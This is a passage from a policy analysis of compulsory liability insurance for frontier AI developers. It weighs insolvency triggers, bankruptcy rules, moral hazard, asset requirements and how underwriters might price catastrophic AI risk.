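The first of Trout's two further reasons for making insurance compulsory is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest companies to be the keenest buyers. If only they buy, insurers raise prices, and safer companies have even less reason to join. Adverse selection matters most where buyers want the cover for themselves, so it is probably a smaller obstacle here than the lack of any demand.

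The other reason is the winner's curse. Suppose three developers estimate the annual chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 1% and 0.1%. The developer with the lowest estimate will probably spend the least on safety and release its models first, so the most successful company may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A compulsory premium makes all three pay according to the insurer's estimate.

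A government could enforce the requirement through a licence. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Weil described a regulator whose main job would be to decide how much insurance each developer needs, based on the largest harm its system could plausibly cause. A developer that bought this insurance would be entitled to a licence. The regulator could still ask a court to stop a model if it thought liability and insurance were not enough.

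### Choosing the trigger

An insurer has to know when its duty to pay begins. The solvency limit of a large developer is uncertain, possibly by more than a trillion dollars, so the contract needs to use an event or a figure as a proxy for that limit, and there are four obvious candidates.

**A bankruptcy filing** has a date and a court record, so nobody can dispute that it happened. But a company's directors usually decide when to file, and American law does not require the company to be insolvent first. A developer with $50 billion that faced $30 billion of claims could file and then ask its insurer to pay the claims.

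Johnson & Johnson tried something similar in 2021. It moved its liability for talc products, which thousands of people blamed for their cancers, into a new subsidiary that filed for bankruptcy within days. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 because the subsidiary could call on about $61.5 billion from its parent and so was not in financial distress. By then the filing had held up the lawsuits for more than a year.

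Directors can also file for bankruptcy too late, after spending the company's remaining money trying to save it. Creditors can sometimes force a company into bankruptcy, but people whose injury claims are still in dispute generally cannot. Even a prompt filing does not establish how much the insurer owes, so victims would have to wait for a court to value their claims.

**A court finding of insolvency** would be more accurate but probably slower. The court would have to decide whether the developer's debts exceeded the fair value of its property. The developer's experts would argue for a low valuation of the business, so that the insurer had to pay sooner, and the insurer's experts would argue for a high one. If the contract used liquidation value, shareholders might keep a profitable business while the insurer paid for harm that the business could have covered.

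Michigan courts already have to value a policyholder's assets when an insurer wrongly refuses to settle a claim, because the insurer owes no more above the policy limit than the policyholder could have paid. Logue defends this rule in some circumstances but warns that the valuation could be quite burdensome. Most American courts that have considered the question ignore the policyholder's assets when deciding what the insurer owes.

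Logue also asks whether the policyholder's claim against its insurer should count as one of its assets. The same question arises for insolvency-triggered cover. A developer with $50 billion of its own, a $150 billion policy and a $190 billion judgment against it would be solvent if the policy counted as an asset, and the cover would never start. The contract would have to exclude the policy when determining whether the developer is insolvent.

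**An unpaid judgment** is a test of a developer's ability to pay that requires no valuation. The victims win in court, the developer fails to pay within, say, 30 days, and the insurer pays the rest. But winning in court can take many years. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in 1989, and the US Supreme Court did not rule on punitive damages until 2008.

A developer with plenty of money might refuse to pay and leave the bill to its insurer, so the insurer would need a right to recover whatever the developer could have paid. Bankruptcy stops lawsuits before they produce judgments, so the contract would also have to treat a claim approved in the bankruptcy as equivalent to a judgment.

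**A fixed dollar attachment point** avoids these arguments. The insurer pays for any proven liability above $50 billion, whether or not the developer is insolvent. Victims still have to prove their claims, but they do not have to wait for anyone to value the company. The weakness is that the developer's solvency limit can change after the attachment point is set. If the limit rises to $80 billion, the insurer pays $30 billion that the developer could have paid itself. If the limit falls to $30 billion, nobody pays for the $20 billion in between.

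The owners can create that gap deliberately by paying themselves a $20 billion dividend. A bankruptcy trustee can recover some transfers made in the two years before the filing, mainly if the company was already insolvent or the transfer left it with too little capital. If the company was healthy when it paid the dividend, the victims might therefore be unable to get any of that money.

Thin subsidiaries are easier to deal with if the law sets a required total for the developer's assets and insurance combined. Suppose the law requires $200 billion in total, and a parent company moves the model into a subsidiary that can pay only $1 billion. The subsidiary then needs $199 billion of cover, at a fair premium of $1.99 billion a year. Its expected payments from its own assets fall to $0.01 billion, so the total cost is still $2 billion and the parent saves nothing. If the law instead required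 a flat $150 billion of insurance, the subsidiary and its insurer could pay only $151 billion, and victims would be left $49 billion short.

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) compare triggers for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They consider court awards accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release money sooner, but events that reliably indicate a catastrophe are hard to choose. They suggest combining the two, so that a technical failure moves money into escrow (an account held by a neutral party) and a court's finding of liability releases it to victims.

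A fixed attachment point, revised regularly, seems the best basis for insolvency-triggered cover because it is the only candidate whose value everyone knows before the accident. The policy would need a clause that lowers the attachment point, and raises the policy limit to match, if the developer turns out to have less money than expected. The insurer should then have a claim against anyone who stripped the company of its assets. That claim would give the insurer a reason to watch dividends and borrowing during the policy term, which victims cannot do. Escrow could provide money for urgent needs while the courts decide the claims.

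### The policy in bankruptcy

Most large claims on cover triggered by insolvency would involve a bankrupt developer. Whether the victims received anything would therefore depend on rules that matter only occasionally in ordinary liability insurance.

Bankruptcy halts lawsuits against a company, but this halt, known as the stay, does not always protect the company's insurer. In 1993 a federal appeals court allowed a dead patient's family to continue their suit against a bankrupt doctor to collect from his malpractice insurer. The court reasoned that because the doctor had no right to keep the insurance money, it did not belong to his other creditors either.

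Courts are more cautious when claims may exceed the policy limit. A.H. Robins went bankrupt after making a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. In 1986, an appeals court held that the company's liability policy was part of the bankrupt estate, the property under the bankruptcy court's control. The stay therefore covered suits that would have used up the policy. This approach is sensible because the first victims to reach court could otherwise take all the money, but it also delays payment. A law requiring cover that begins at insolvency could place the insurance money in a trust that belongs only to victims and divides it in proportion to their losses.

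The insurer's duty to pay also has to continue if the developer becomes insolvent. Some older liability policies only reimbursed what the policyholder had paid, so the insurer owed nothing when a bankrupt policyholder paid nothing. New York and California, among other states, now require liability policies to provide that the policyholder's insolvency does not release the insurer from paying.

Those laws may not settle what happens to the deductible. An insurer could argue that, under the policy's wording, cover starts only after the developer has actually paid $50 billion, which a bankrupt company might never do. In 2008 a California appeals court held that similar wording barred the chip company Qualcomm from collecting from its excess insurers, because it had settled with its primary insurer for less than the full primary limit. An insolvency-triggered policy should require the insurer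 to pay once the developer's liability exceeds $50 billion, whether or not the developer has paid its share.

The law should forbid "pay first" clauses in insolvency-triggered cover. These clauses require the policyholder to pay a claim before the insurer reimburses it, which would defeat the purpose of cover that begins when the developer cannot pay. AI developers might want such a clause if they formed a mutual insurer like the clubs through which many shipowners insure their liabilities. Shipowners own these clubs, whose rules have traditionally included "pay first" clauses. In 1990 Britain's House of Lords upheld the clauses against cargo owners with claims against insolvent shipowners, so the clubs owed nothing because their members had not paid. A 2010 British statute made the clauses ineffective against the victims of insolvent policyholders, except in marine claims that do not involve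 death or personal injury.

Victims also need a way to collect from the insurer. In most American states they must first win a judgment against the policyholder, which the bankruptcy stay prevents unless the court makes an exception. Wisconsin lets people injured by negligence sue the insurer from the start. Louisiana ended most direct suits in 2024 but kept them for cases where the policyholder is bankrupt or insolvent. The British statute lets victims of an insolvent policyholder establish its liability and collect from the insurer in the same proceedings. A rule like Louisiana's or Britain's would work well for AI developers, because victims would need it only when the developer was insolvent.

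A claim can also fail because it comes too late. Many commercial policies cover only claims made during the policy year, and a bankrupt developer may not renew. If a model introduces a flaw into hospital software in March and the flaw injures patients the following year, a policy that has lapsed by then would pay nothing. The required policy should cover harm caused by events in the policy year no matter when the victims bring their claims, or at least if they do so within a long period afterwards.

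Insurers sometimes refuse to pay because the policyholder lied or broke the policy's safety conditions. Trout lists this as one way they discourage carelessness. But refusal does not hurt a developer that is already bankrupt, and it leaves the victims with nothing. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an undated policy memo, proposes reserving refusal for serious breaches and deliberate misrepresentation, and using surcharges or larger deductibles for minor breaches. For cover that begins at insolvency, the law should probably go further and make the insurer pay victims in every case. The insurer could enforce its conditions while the developer was still in business, by raising the premium or threatening to cancel.

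### Who gains from the insurer's money

Insurance for victims also helps the developer's other creditors. In the grid accident, the developer had $15 billion left to pay $50 billion of ordinary claims. If an insurer had paid the $35 billion of damages above the developer's solvency limit, only $15 billion of those claims would have remained, and all claimants would have recovered in full. Suppliers and bondholders would have received $3.5 billion of the $35 billion benefit.

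If the policy limit is lower than the total loss, how much each group collects depends on the rules for distributing the money. The table shows what each group would collect if the policy paid only $20 billion.

| Treatment of the insurer's $20bn | Victims collect (owed $45bn) | Suppliers and bondholders collect (owed $5bn) |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $13.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Shared among all ordinary creditors | $31.5bn | $3.5bn |
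| Paid to victims, whose claim on the developer falls by $20bn | $32.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Paid to victims, who keep their full claim on the developer | $33.5bn | $1.5bn |

The last rule gives victims the whole benefit of the policy. The law could adopt it by letting them claim the full $45 billion in the bankruptcy until they have been paid in full. This would also stop bondholders from relying on the victims' insurance when deciding how much to lend.

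Paying accident victims before everyone else would help them even without insurance, but lenders would recover less. The victims would collect the developer's whole $20 billion and still be $25 billion short. Lenders would therefore have a reason to ask how dangerous the developer's models were before lending against its data centres.

### Who decides whether to settle

Most large lawsuits end in a settlement, and insolvency-triggered cover gives the developer and its insurer different incentives to settle. Suppose victims sue for $200 billion, have a 50% chance of winning, and offer to settle for $45 billion. The developer can lose at most $50 billion at trial, so its expected loss is $25 billion and it refuses the offer. The insurer would pay nothing under the settlement but expects to pay $75 billion if the case goes to trial. The developer's refusal therefore leaves the two with a combined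 expected loss of $100 billion instead of the $45 billion settlement.

Ordinary liability insurance often creates the opposite conflict. In an example from Logue, a victim claims $100,000 from someone with a $50,000 policy, has a 50% chance of winning, and offers to settle for $40,000. The policyholder wants to accept, because the insurer would pay the whole settlement. The insurer refuses, because it expects to lose only $25,000 at trial. Courts responded by requiring insurers to consider their policyholders' interests.

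In a 1980 case involving the supermarket chain Safeway, California's supreme court held that a policyholder has no duty to protect its excess insurer by accepting a reasonable settlement, unless the policy imposes one. A policy triggered by insolvency should therefore impose that duty, or let the insurer contribute to a settlement before its cover would normally begin. In the example, the insurer could offer $25 billion towards the $45 billion settlement. The developer would pay the other $20 billion, less than the $25 billion it expects to lose at trial, and the insurer would save an expected $50 billion.

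After a developer files for bankruptcy, its managers may agree to inflated claims in return for the victims' votes on a reorganisation plan, since the insurer will pay the difference. The US Supreme Court gave insurers some protection in 2024, when it ruled that an insurer responsible for paying claims in a bankruptcy may object to the plan.

### Other ways to guarantee payment

An ordinary excess policy with a $50 billion attachment point would divide the loss as insolvency-triggered cover would, as long as the developer could pay $50 billion. If the developer could pay only $30 billion, the excess insurer would normally still start paying only above $50 billion. American courts have mostly refused to make excess insurers pay from a lower point when the primary insurer has failed. Companies also choose how much excess cover to buy, and they buy it to protect themselves.

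A surety bond is more similar to this kind of cover. The surety, usually an insurance company, promises a third party that it will pay if the bonded company fails to meet an obligation. For example, a state might require a bond from an oil company to guarantee that someone will seal its wells. After paying, the surety can demand the money back from the company, so it acts more like a lender than an insurer and often asks for collateral. This right to repayment is worth little once the company has failed, but it discourages a solvent company from leaving its debts to the surety. A bond can also bind the surety even if the company obtained it by fraud, which helps victims. Insolvency-triggered cover could include both the right to repayment and the protection against fraud while remaining insurance.

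A minimum asset requirement does not need an insurer. The law might forbid a developer to run the model in the example unless it had $200 billion available for damages. The developer would then bear the whole loss, and nobody outside the company would need to judge how careful it was. But the developer would have to raise another $150 billion and keep it safe. If investors lost 5% a year by tying up their money, the cost would be $7.5 billion a year, five times the fair insurance premium. An insurer also has to hold capital, but it can use the same capital to cover many unrelated risks. Shavell warns that asset requirements may exclude companies whose activities are worth having, and compulsory insurance can do the same.

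Economic theory does not clearly favour asset requirements or insurance requirements. Trout, drawing on Shavell's work and a 2019 paper by Kim and Koh, reports that asset requirements might work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how large the accident would be. AI developers control both, because they can test a model before release to make an accident less likely and limit how many systems the model operates to keep an accident small.

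A parent guarantee makes a richer company responsible for a subsidiary's debts. If Google's parent, Alphabet, guaranteed the liabilities of the subsidiary that trained its models, Alphabet could not escape a judgment by keeping the subsidiary poor. A guarantee costs almost nothing to write and needs no outside capital. It does not help with independent start-ups or with harm that the parent could not pay for, and does not give anyone outside the corporate group a financial reason to examine the models.

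These arrangements can also support cover triggered by insolvency, because the insurer's attachment point is useful only if the developer can pay everything below it. The memo on mandatory insurance suggests backing a developer's deductible with a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay), escrow or a parent guarantee. A developer with a $50 billion attachment point might have to secure the first $5 billion in one of these ways. Victims could then receive some money while the courts valued the rest of the company.

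## Moral hazard: why payable losses are left uninsured

Insolvency-triggered cover leaves a developer to pay for every accident it can afford. A government could instead require AI developers to carry ordinary policies, which companies normally buy to reduce what accidents cost them. The objection to ordinary policies is moral hazard, because a developer whose insurer will pay for a $5 billion accident has less reason to spend money on preventing one.

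According to the memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an insured AI developer might test its models only against obvious attacks, keep thin records of what they do, and release more capable models sooner. It might also prefer safety measures that are easy to show an insurer over ones that reduce the danger. After an accident, it might be slower to fix or withdraw the model because the insurer would share the cost of the delay.

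### The argument for starting at the solvency limit

Developers already bear the losses they can pay. A developer with a solvency limit of $50 billion that causes $5 billion of harm owes all of it, so it has a financial reason to prevent the accident, as long as it expects courts to hold it liable.

Insuring the $5 billion weakens the developer's incentive to take care unless the premium fully reflects that care. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of the accident from 2% a year to 1%, which reduces the expected loss by $50 million. If the insurer lowered the premium by $50 million, insurance would not affect the developer's decision. If the insurer lowered it by only $10 million, the developer would not spend $30 million on the measure, though it would have done so without insurance.

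Premiums do not exactly reflect how careful customers are, because insurers cannot see everything their customers do. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that insurers cannot price moral hazard because they cannot see which AI models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safety controls exist. A frontier developer's insurer would have only a handful of customers and could examine each one more closely. But it might still put a developer that tests its models rigorously in the same price category as one that does not. The memo points out that the careful developer would then be subsidising the careless one.

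A developer that must pay for a loss itself has a full incentive to prevent it, and insuring that loss leaves only a partial incentive. Losses beyond what the developer can pay give it no additional incentive, so even the partial incentive that comes with insurance is an improvement there. Insurance should therefore cover only the losses above that limit.

Evidence from pollution insurance gives this some indirect support. Trout reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution at best made companies slightly more careful and sometimes made them less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as large oil spills, appears to have reduced harm. However, these findings compare kinds of pollution, not policies with different attachment points.

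### How closely the premium follows care

The advantage of a high attachment point depends on premium responsiveness, r, the share of a change in expected insured loss that shows up in the premium. If a safety measure reduces the insurer's expected payments by $100 million a year and the insurer lowers the premium by $30 million, r is 0.3. The comparison below is derived from the earlier model, not from measurements, and nobody yet knows what r would be for a frontier developer.

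Suppose a precaution lowers the annual probability of an accident by d. As before, L is the harm and A is the solvency limit. Under insolvency-triggered cover, the developer's expected payments from its own assets fall by d × A and the insurer's expected payments fall by d × (L − A). The insurer passes on a share r of its saving, so the precaution saves the developer:

d × [A + r × (L − A)]

Under first-dollar cover for the whole loss, the insurer pays everything, and the developer saves only through its premium:

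d × r × L

The saving under insolvency-triggered cover is larger by d × A × (1 − r). The two savings are equal only when r is 1, meaning the premium follows care exactly.

In the running example, the developer can pay $50 billion, the accident causes $200 billion of harm, and the precaution lowers the probability of the accident by half a percentage point.

| r | Saving under insolvency-triggered cover | Saving under first-dollar cover |
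|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.25bn | nothing |
| 0.2 | $0.40bn | $0.20bn |
| 0.4 | $0.55bn | $0.40bn |
| 0.8 | $0.85bn | $0.80bn |
| 1 | $1bn | $1bn |

The precaution costs $0.4 billion a year, so the developer takes it when r exceeds 0.2 under insolvency-triggered cover, but only when r exceeds 0.4 under first-dollar cover. When r is 0, insolvency-triggered cover leaves the developer with the same $0.25 billion incentive it had without insurance, while first-dollar cover removes that incentive. If r is below 0.25, first-dollar cover gives the developer less reason to be careful than having no insurance.

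Some real schemes have an r of roughly 0. America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout expects funds of this kind to create the worst moral hazard.

The value of r can also vary between precautions. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes premiums that depend only on rough indicators such as a company's size, its industry and how widely it has deployed its AI. Under such a premium, a developer would pay much less if it withdrew its model from half its customers, but the same if it doubled its safety testing. Insurance priced this way could discourage reckless expansion without encouraging more testing.

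In an example from Shavell, a person with $200,000 faces a possible liability of $1 million and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover. An accident would take everything the person owned with or without the insurance, so the usual moral hazard does not arise. But after paying the premium, the person has only $170,000 left to lose, and so slightly less reason to be careful.

The developer in the running example would pay a premium of about $1.5 billion, which leaves it $48.5 billion to lose. When r is 0, the precaution would therefore save it $242.5 million instead of $250 million. This 3% reduction is too small to affect the choice between the designs.

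The more important qualification is that the moral hazard argument applies mainly to accidents the developer could survive, and much less to the catastrophes that led people to propose compulsory insurance. If a first-dollar policy paid only the first $150 billion of the $200 billion accident, the developer would still lose its $50 billion, so its incentive to prevent that accident would be the same as under insolvency-triggered cover. But a $40 billion accident would cost the developer $40 billion under insolvency-triggered cover and nothing under the first-dollar policy.

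### Harm above the solvency limit

The premium is the developer's only financial incentive to prevent harm above the solvency limit. If r is 0, insolvency-triggered cover compensates victims but does nothing to prevent accidents.

The attachment point matters most for rich developers, which have a lot of their own money to lose. A developer with a solvency limit above $80 billion would take the precaution under insolvency-triggered cover whatever the value of r. If the limit were $1 billion, the developer would take the precaution when r exceeded 0.397 under insolvency-triggered cover and 0.4 under first-dollar cover, so the attachment point would make almost no difference.

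Weil doubts that the most extreme risks would affect premiums. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, so the insurer would have little more at stake than a paid auditor. For these risks, r would be close to 0, and no attachment point could make up for that.

Insolvency-triggered cover also leaves a developer free to buy ordinary insurance for smaller losses. If it bought $10 billion of first-dollar cover and the compulsory policy still started at $50 billion, it would have only $40 billion of its own money at stake. A government could ban the ordinary policy. Shavell notes that the law already forbids insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties, and that a ban can make people who dislike risk more careful. But large customers often insist that their suppliers carry insurance, so a complete ban would be disruptive. It would be simpler to make the developer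 pay a minimum share of every large loss itself.

### Companies close to failure

The argument also depends on the developer having something to lose, and a company about to run out of money has less to lose. Suppose a developer with $2 billion left could release a model without finishing its safety tests. The release has a 20% chance of earning $5 billion, an expected gain of $1 billion, but adds a 1% chance of a $200 billion accident, an expected harm of $2 billion. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $2 billion in an accident, an expected loss of $20 million, so it releases the model.

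If an insurer covered the other $198 billion and charged for the whole increase in risk, the premium would rise by $1.98 billion and the developer would wait. The developer would still take the gamble if r were below about 0.5. The insurer would also have to find out about the plan in time to raise the premium.

Trout cites studies which found that companies with thin profit margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries. The economists Evans and Gilpatric argue that minimum asset requirements would help such companies more than insurance would, even if insurers could see exactly how much care a company takes. Trout objects that an asset requirement would push a struggling company closer to bankruptcy, and that insurers can do more than adjust premiums, for example by refusing cover. Trout is right about the extra pressure, but a large compulsory premium would also add to it.

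Some companies no longer exist by the time their victims sue. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. Trout points out that a deductible is useless if the policyholder has gone out of business by then. A developer that expected to close before anyone discovered a flaw in its models would have little reason to fear even a $50 billion deductible.

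### Lenders and juries

Lenders have a reason to watch a company that might lose their money, but insurance for victims can weaken that reason. In the grid accident described earlier, suppliers and bondholders lost $3.5 billion of the $5 billion the developer owed them. If the annual chance of the accident were 1%, they would expect to lose $35 million a year, or 0.7% of what they were owed. They might charge that much more in interest, and less if the developer became safer. With $35 billion of insurance for the victims, the suppliers and bondholders would recover everything and could stop asking about safety.

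This seems a minor drawback, because the insurer would have ten times as much at stake as the lenders and suppliers. A precaution that halved the chance of the accident would save them $17.5 million a year and the insurer $175 million. The insurer would need to pass on only a tenth of its saving to replace any discount the lenders and suppliers might have offered.

Insurance could also affect how much victims win. The memo says that American federal courts do not allow evidence of insurance to prove negligence, but that jurors in mock trials often discuss insurance anyway. Some experiments found that mentioning it raised awards, while others found no reliable effect. Jurors may already know that the law requires AI developers to be insured.

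Larger awards would raise both premiums and the payments developers make themselves, so they are more likely to make developers pay for more than the harm they caused than to make them less careful. The effect is probably small for a company that jurors already know is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It could be greater for a small developer, since research cited in the memo suggests that lawyers prefer to sue defendants who can pay.

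### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

If insurance can make developers less careful, a government might instead require them to hold enough assets to pay for losses themselves. Trout says the choice depends on whether a company mainly controls the likelihood of an accident or its size. That distinction comes from two economic models, but it leaves out a more important difference between the models, which is whether the insurance can cause moral hazard.

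In Shavell's 2005 model, people differ in how much they own and in how much they would gain from a risky activity. The government can see their assets but not how careful they are. An asset requirement excludes everyone who owns less than a set amount. An insurance requirement lets poorer people take part if their assets and insurance together reach the required total.

Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better for society than the best asset requirement. An asset requirement determines who may take part but does not make anyone more careful. Someone with $100,000 and no insurance reduces their expected loss by $100 if they cut the chance of a large accident by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of insurance, the same person would save $500 in premiums alone.

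When insurers cannot observe how much care people take, either an asset requirement or an insurance requirement can be better. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does harm of 100, and taking care costs 2.49 and lowers its probability from 15% to 10%. A person who owns 50 takes care, because it saves 2.5 in expected payments. If that person had to spend even 1 on a premium, care would save only 2.45, less than it costs. A low insurance requirement would let poorer people take part in the activity without taking care, and one high enough to exclude them would lead the richer people to stop taking care. An asset requirement of 50 avoids both problems. Without insurance, care saves the person only 0.01 more than it costs, so the example shows that an insurance requirement can do worse than an asset requirement, but not that it would do much worse.

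In another example, the probability of an accident is 10% however much care people take. The expected harm is 10, so people who would gain 15 from the activity should take part and people who would gain 5 should not. Compulsory insurance makes everyone pay for the expected harm, so only those who would gain 15 take part. An asset requirement would have to be set at 50 to deter those who would gain 5, and it would also exclude poorer people who should take part.

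Shavell thinks full compulsory insurance is desirable for firms that endanger strangers, if insurers can observe how careful the firms are and the firms can borrow against their profits to pay the premium. If insurers cannot observe how careful the firms are, requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets may be better.

Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, change one assumption by fixing the probability of an accident and letting people control only how much harm it does. In the running example, a developer would have a 1% annual chance of an accident and could spend $0.4 billion a year to limit the harm to $100 billion instead of $200 billion.

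In the model, a developer in this position takes the precaution only if it has at least $140 billion, and takes no care at all if it has less. With $140 billion, a careful developer would pay $100 billion after an accident and keep $40 billion, while a careless one would lose everything. A 1% chance of saving $40 billion is worth $0.4 billion, which is what the precaution costs.

Kim and Koh conclude that the best policy may be to exclude everyone below the threshold, even though the threshold is higher than the harm a careful developer would do. In Shavell's model, by contrast, the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm. Kim and Koh also prove that the best insurance requirement is never worse than the best asset requirement, and is better whenever restricting entry is worthwhile.

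Kim and Koh acknowledge that moral hazard cannot arise in their model, because the fixed probability of an accident also fixes the premium. Their result therefore does not show that insurance works better than assets whenever companies control the size of an accident. Shavell reaches the same ranking when insurers can observe care.

The result also depends on the insurer paying first. Suppose the developer had $50 billion and bought $90 billion of cover to reach the $140 billion threshold. If it limited the harm to $100 billion, the insurer would pay $90 billion and the developer would keep $40 billion. Under insolvency-triggered cover, the developer would pay first, so it would lose its $50 billion whether the accident did $100 billion or $200 billion of harm. Only a lower premium would reward it for limiting the damage. This is a weakness of insolvency-triggered cover, because limiting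 how many systems an AI agent controls may be one of the best ways to prevent a catastrophe.

### The case for insuring smaller losses

An insurer that pays only for losses above $50 billion might collect premiums for decades without receiving a claim. If it also covered smaller losses, it would learn from the claims what goes wrong at AI companies and which precautions work. Trout reports that insurers usually enter a new market by selling limited cover and waiting for data on losses.

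The insurer could get much of this information without paying the claims. The law could require developers to report every serious incident and settlement below the attachment point, in a standard form that insurers share. But an insurer investigates more thoroughly when its own money is at stake, and a developer might leave embarrassing details out of its reports.

Insurers pay attention to large exposures even when claims are rare, although smaller claims would bring them into more regular contact with the developer. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Trout expects that a requirement covering many small losses at many companies would weaken insurers' efforts to prevent accidents. Trout would therefore aim compulsory insurance at catastrophic risks and a few frontier developers.

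Victims of smaller accidents might receive their money sooner from an insurer, which has staff to assess claims. A developer could get the same service by hiring an insurer to handle claims while paying the damages itself.

Moral hazard may also be weaker for rare accidents than the formulas imply. In experiments that Trout cites, insurance reduced people's care less when the loss was very unlikely, perhaps because they gave little thought to such losses anyway. If developers behave similarly, insuring a $40 billion accident that happens once a century would reduce their care less than insuring one that happens every few years. But the experiments tested individuals, and a company with a risk department may respond more as the formulas predict.

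These arguments justify giving insurers information about smaller losses and perhaps having them pay a modest share, but not having them pay the full amount.

### Deductibles and co-payment

A compromise is to start the insurance below the solvency limit but make the developer pay a large part of each loss. The developer's share could be a deductible or a co-payment, which is a percentage of each loss.

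The law professors Abraham and Schwarcz argue that a deductible is simply the absence of insurance, not a way of controlling moral hazard. Trout finds this misleading and cites research on health insurance, because even a small deductible can change behaviour a great deal. A patient may skip an unnecessary appointment to avoid a small fee, but a frontier developer probably would not respond in the same way. With no deductible, the developer in the running example would take the $0.4 billion precaution only if r exceeded 0.4. A $10 billion deductible would lower that threshold to 0.37, a $20 billion deductible to 0.33, and the full $50 billion deductible to 0.2.

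Deductibles are good at discouraging accidents the developer can pay for, but once a loss exceeds the deductible, the developer has no direct reason to stop it growing. A co-payment gives the developer a reason because the amount it owes grows with the loss. With a 25% co-payment, it would pay $25 billion of a $100 billion loss and $50 billion of a $200 billion loss.

The next table, also a derivation, shows how responsive the premium must be before the developer takes each of three precautions:

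- **Fewer catastrophes:** the $0.4 billion precaution that halves the 1% chance of a $200 billion accident.
- **Fewer payable accidents:** a $0.2 billion precaution that halves a 2% chance of a $40 billion accident.
- **Smaller catastrophes:** a $0.4 billion precaution that limits the $200 billion accident to $100 billion.

| Policy | Fewer catastrophes | Fewer payable accidents | Smaller catastrophes |
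|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency-triggered, above $50bn | r above 0.2 | any r | r above 0.4 |
| First-dollar, whole loss | r above 0.4 | r above 0.5 | r above 0.4 |
| First-dollar, $150bn policy limit | r above 0.2 | r above 0.5 | any r |
| 25% co-payment on every loss | r above 0.2 | r above 0.33 | r above 0.2 |
| $20bn deductible, then a co-payment of one-sixth | r above 0.2 | any r | r above 0.28 |

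Under the last policy, the developer pays a deductible of $20 billion and a co-payment of one sixth of the rest, which comes to $50 billion on a $200 billion loss. This policy does at least as well as insolvency-triggered cover in every column, because a developer that kept the harm to $100 billion would still have almost $17 billion left.

The combined policy does not always do better. If the precaution against the $40 billion accident cost $0.3 billion instead of $0.2 billion, the developer would take it at any r under insolvency-triggered cover, but only at r above 0.4 under the combined policy. The insurer would also have to pay almost $17 billion after that accident, even though the developer could have paid that amount itself. The combined policy also requires the developer to have money left for its share of the largest losses, so the insurer should pay victims in full and then recover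 that share from the developer.

According to the memo, badly set deductibles and co-payments can lead policyholders to delay reporting losses. A developer that will bear most of a loss itself may want to keep the accident secret, so a policy with a high attachment point should also require prompt reports of accidents with losses below that point.

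## Whether insurers can price the risk and make developers safer

For harm above its solvency limit, a developer's only financial reason to take care is the premium. An insurer can charge enough to cover its claims without giving developers that reason. Suppose two developers each buy $10 billion of cover. One has a 0.5% annual chance of an accident that uses up the whole policy, and the other has a 1.5% chance. Fair premiums would be $50 million and $150 million. An insurer that could not tell the two apart might charge each $100 million. It would break even on average, but the safer developer would pay twice its fair premium, and neither would save anything by becoming safer.

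### How an underwriter would set the premium

An underwriter, who decides for the insurer which risks to accept and at what price, normally starts with past claims. Frontier developers have few claims to study, and a claim from two years ago concerns a model that is now obsolete. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting instead with tests of the AI system and records of how customers use it. The underwriter would adjust the resulting estimate for the system's design, its safeguards and the industry that uses it, then add a charge for losses that could hit many policyholders at once. The paper has 37 authors, including employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

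That method is mainly for businesses that build or use AI agents. For frontier developers, Weil lists the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer has deployed its models. Capability evaluations would help the underwriter judge how much damage a model could do, for example whether it can break into an electricity company's network. Safety evaluations would show how often the model ignores its instructions or helps someone who plainly intends harm. The underwriter would also inspect the developer's security, because a thief who copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards.

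Trout points out that some of this information is easier to get for AI than it was for nuclear power, because an insurer can cheaply attack a working AI system to see how it fails (red-teaming) but cannot do that to a reactor.

Estimating losses in dollars from test results is harder. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes a way to estimate insured losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what its customers could lose. This method should work best for frequent, modest losses, such as wrong refunds. A test can show that a model can help design a weapon, but not how many people will try or how many will succeed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse.

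Underwriters charge more when they are unsure. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy limit each year. After talking to insurers, Trout expected a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes to cost 6% to 10%. A 6% premium would equal the insurer's expected losses only if it expected to pay out the whole policy limit about once every 17 years. Much of the price would therefore be a loading, an extra charge for uncertainty and for the capital the insurer has to hold.

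The loading for uncertainty can give a developer a reason to share information with its insurer. Suppose an insurer sells $300 million of cover and thinks the annual chance of a total loss is 1%. Because the evidence is thin, the insurer charges as if the chance were 4%, or $12 million, and adds $6 million for capital and expenses. The developer then lets the insurer examine its test records. The insurer still thinks the chance is 1%, but is now confident enough to charge as if it were 1.5%. The premium falls from $18 million to $10.5 million.

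Weil likes this effect and calls the surcharge "a tax on opacity and misalignment". But in the example the developer saved $7.5 million without making its model any safer. A developer might reasonably conclude that reassuring the insurer is more profitable than improving its safeguards. The surcharge is useful as long as unsafe models fail the tests that reassure insurers.

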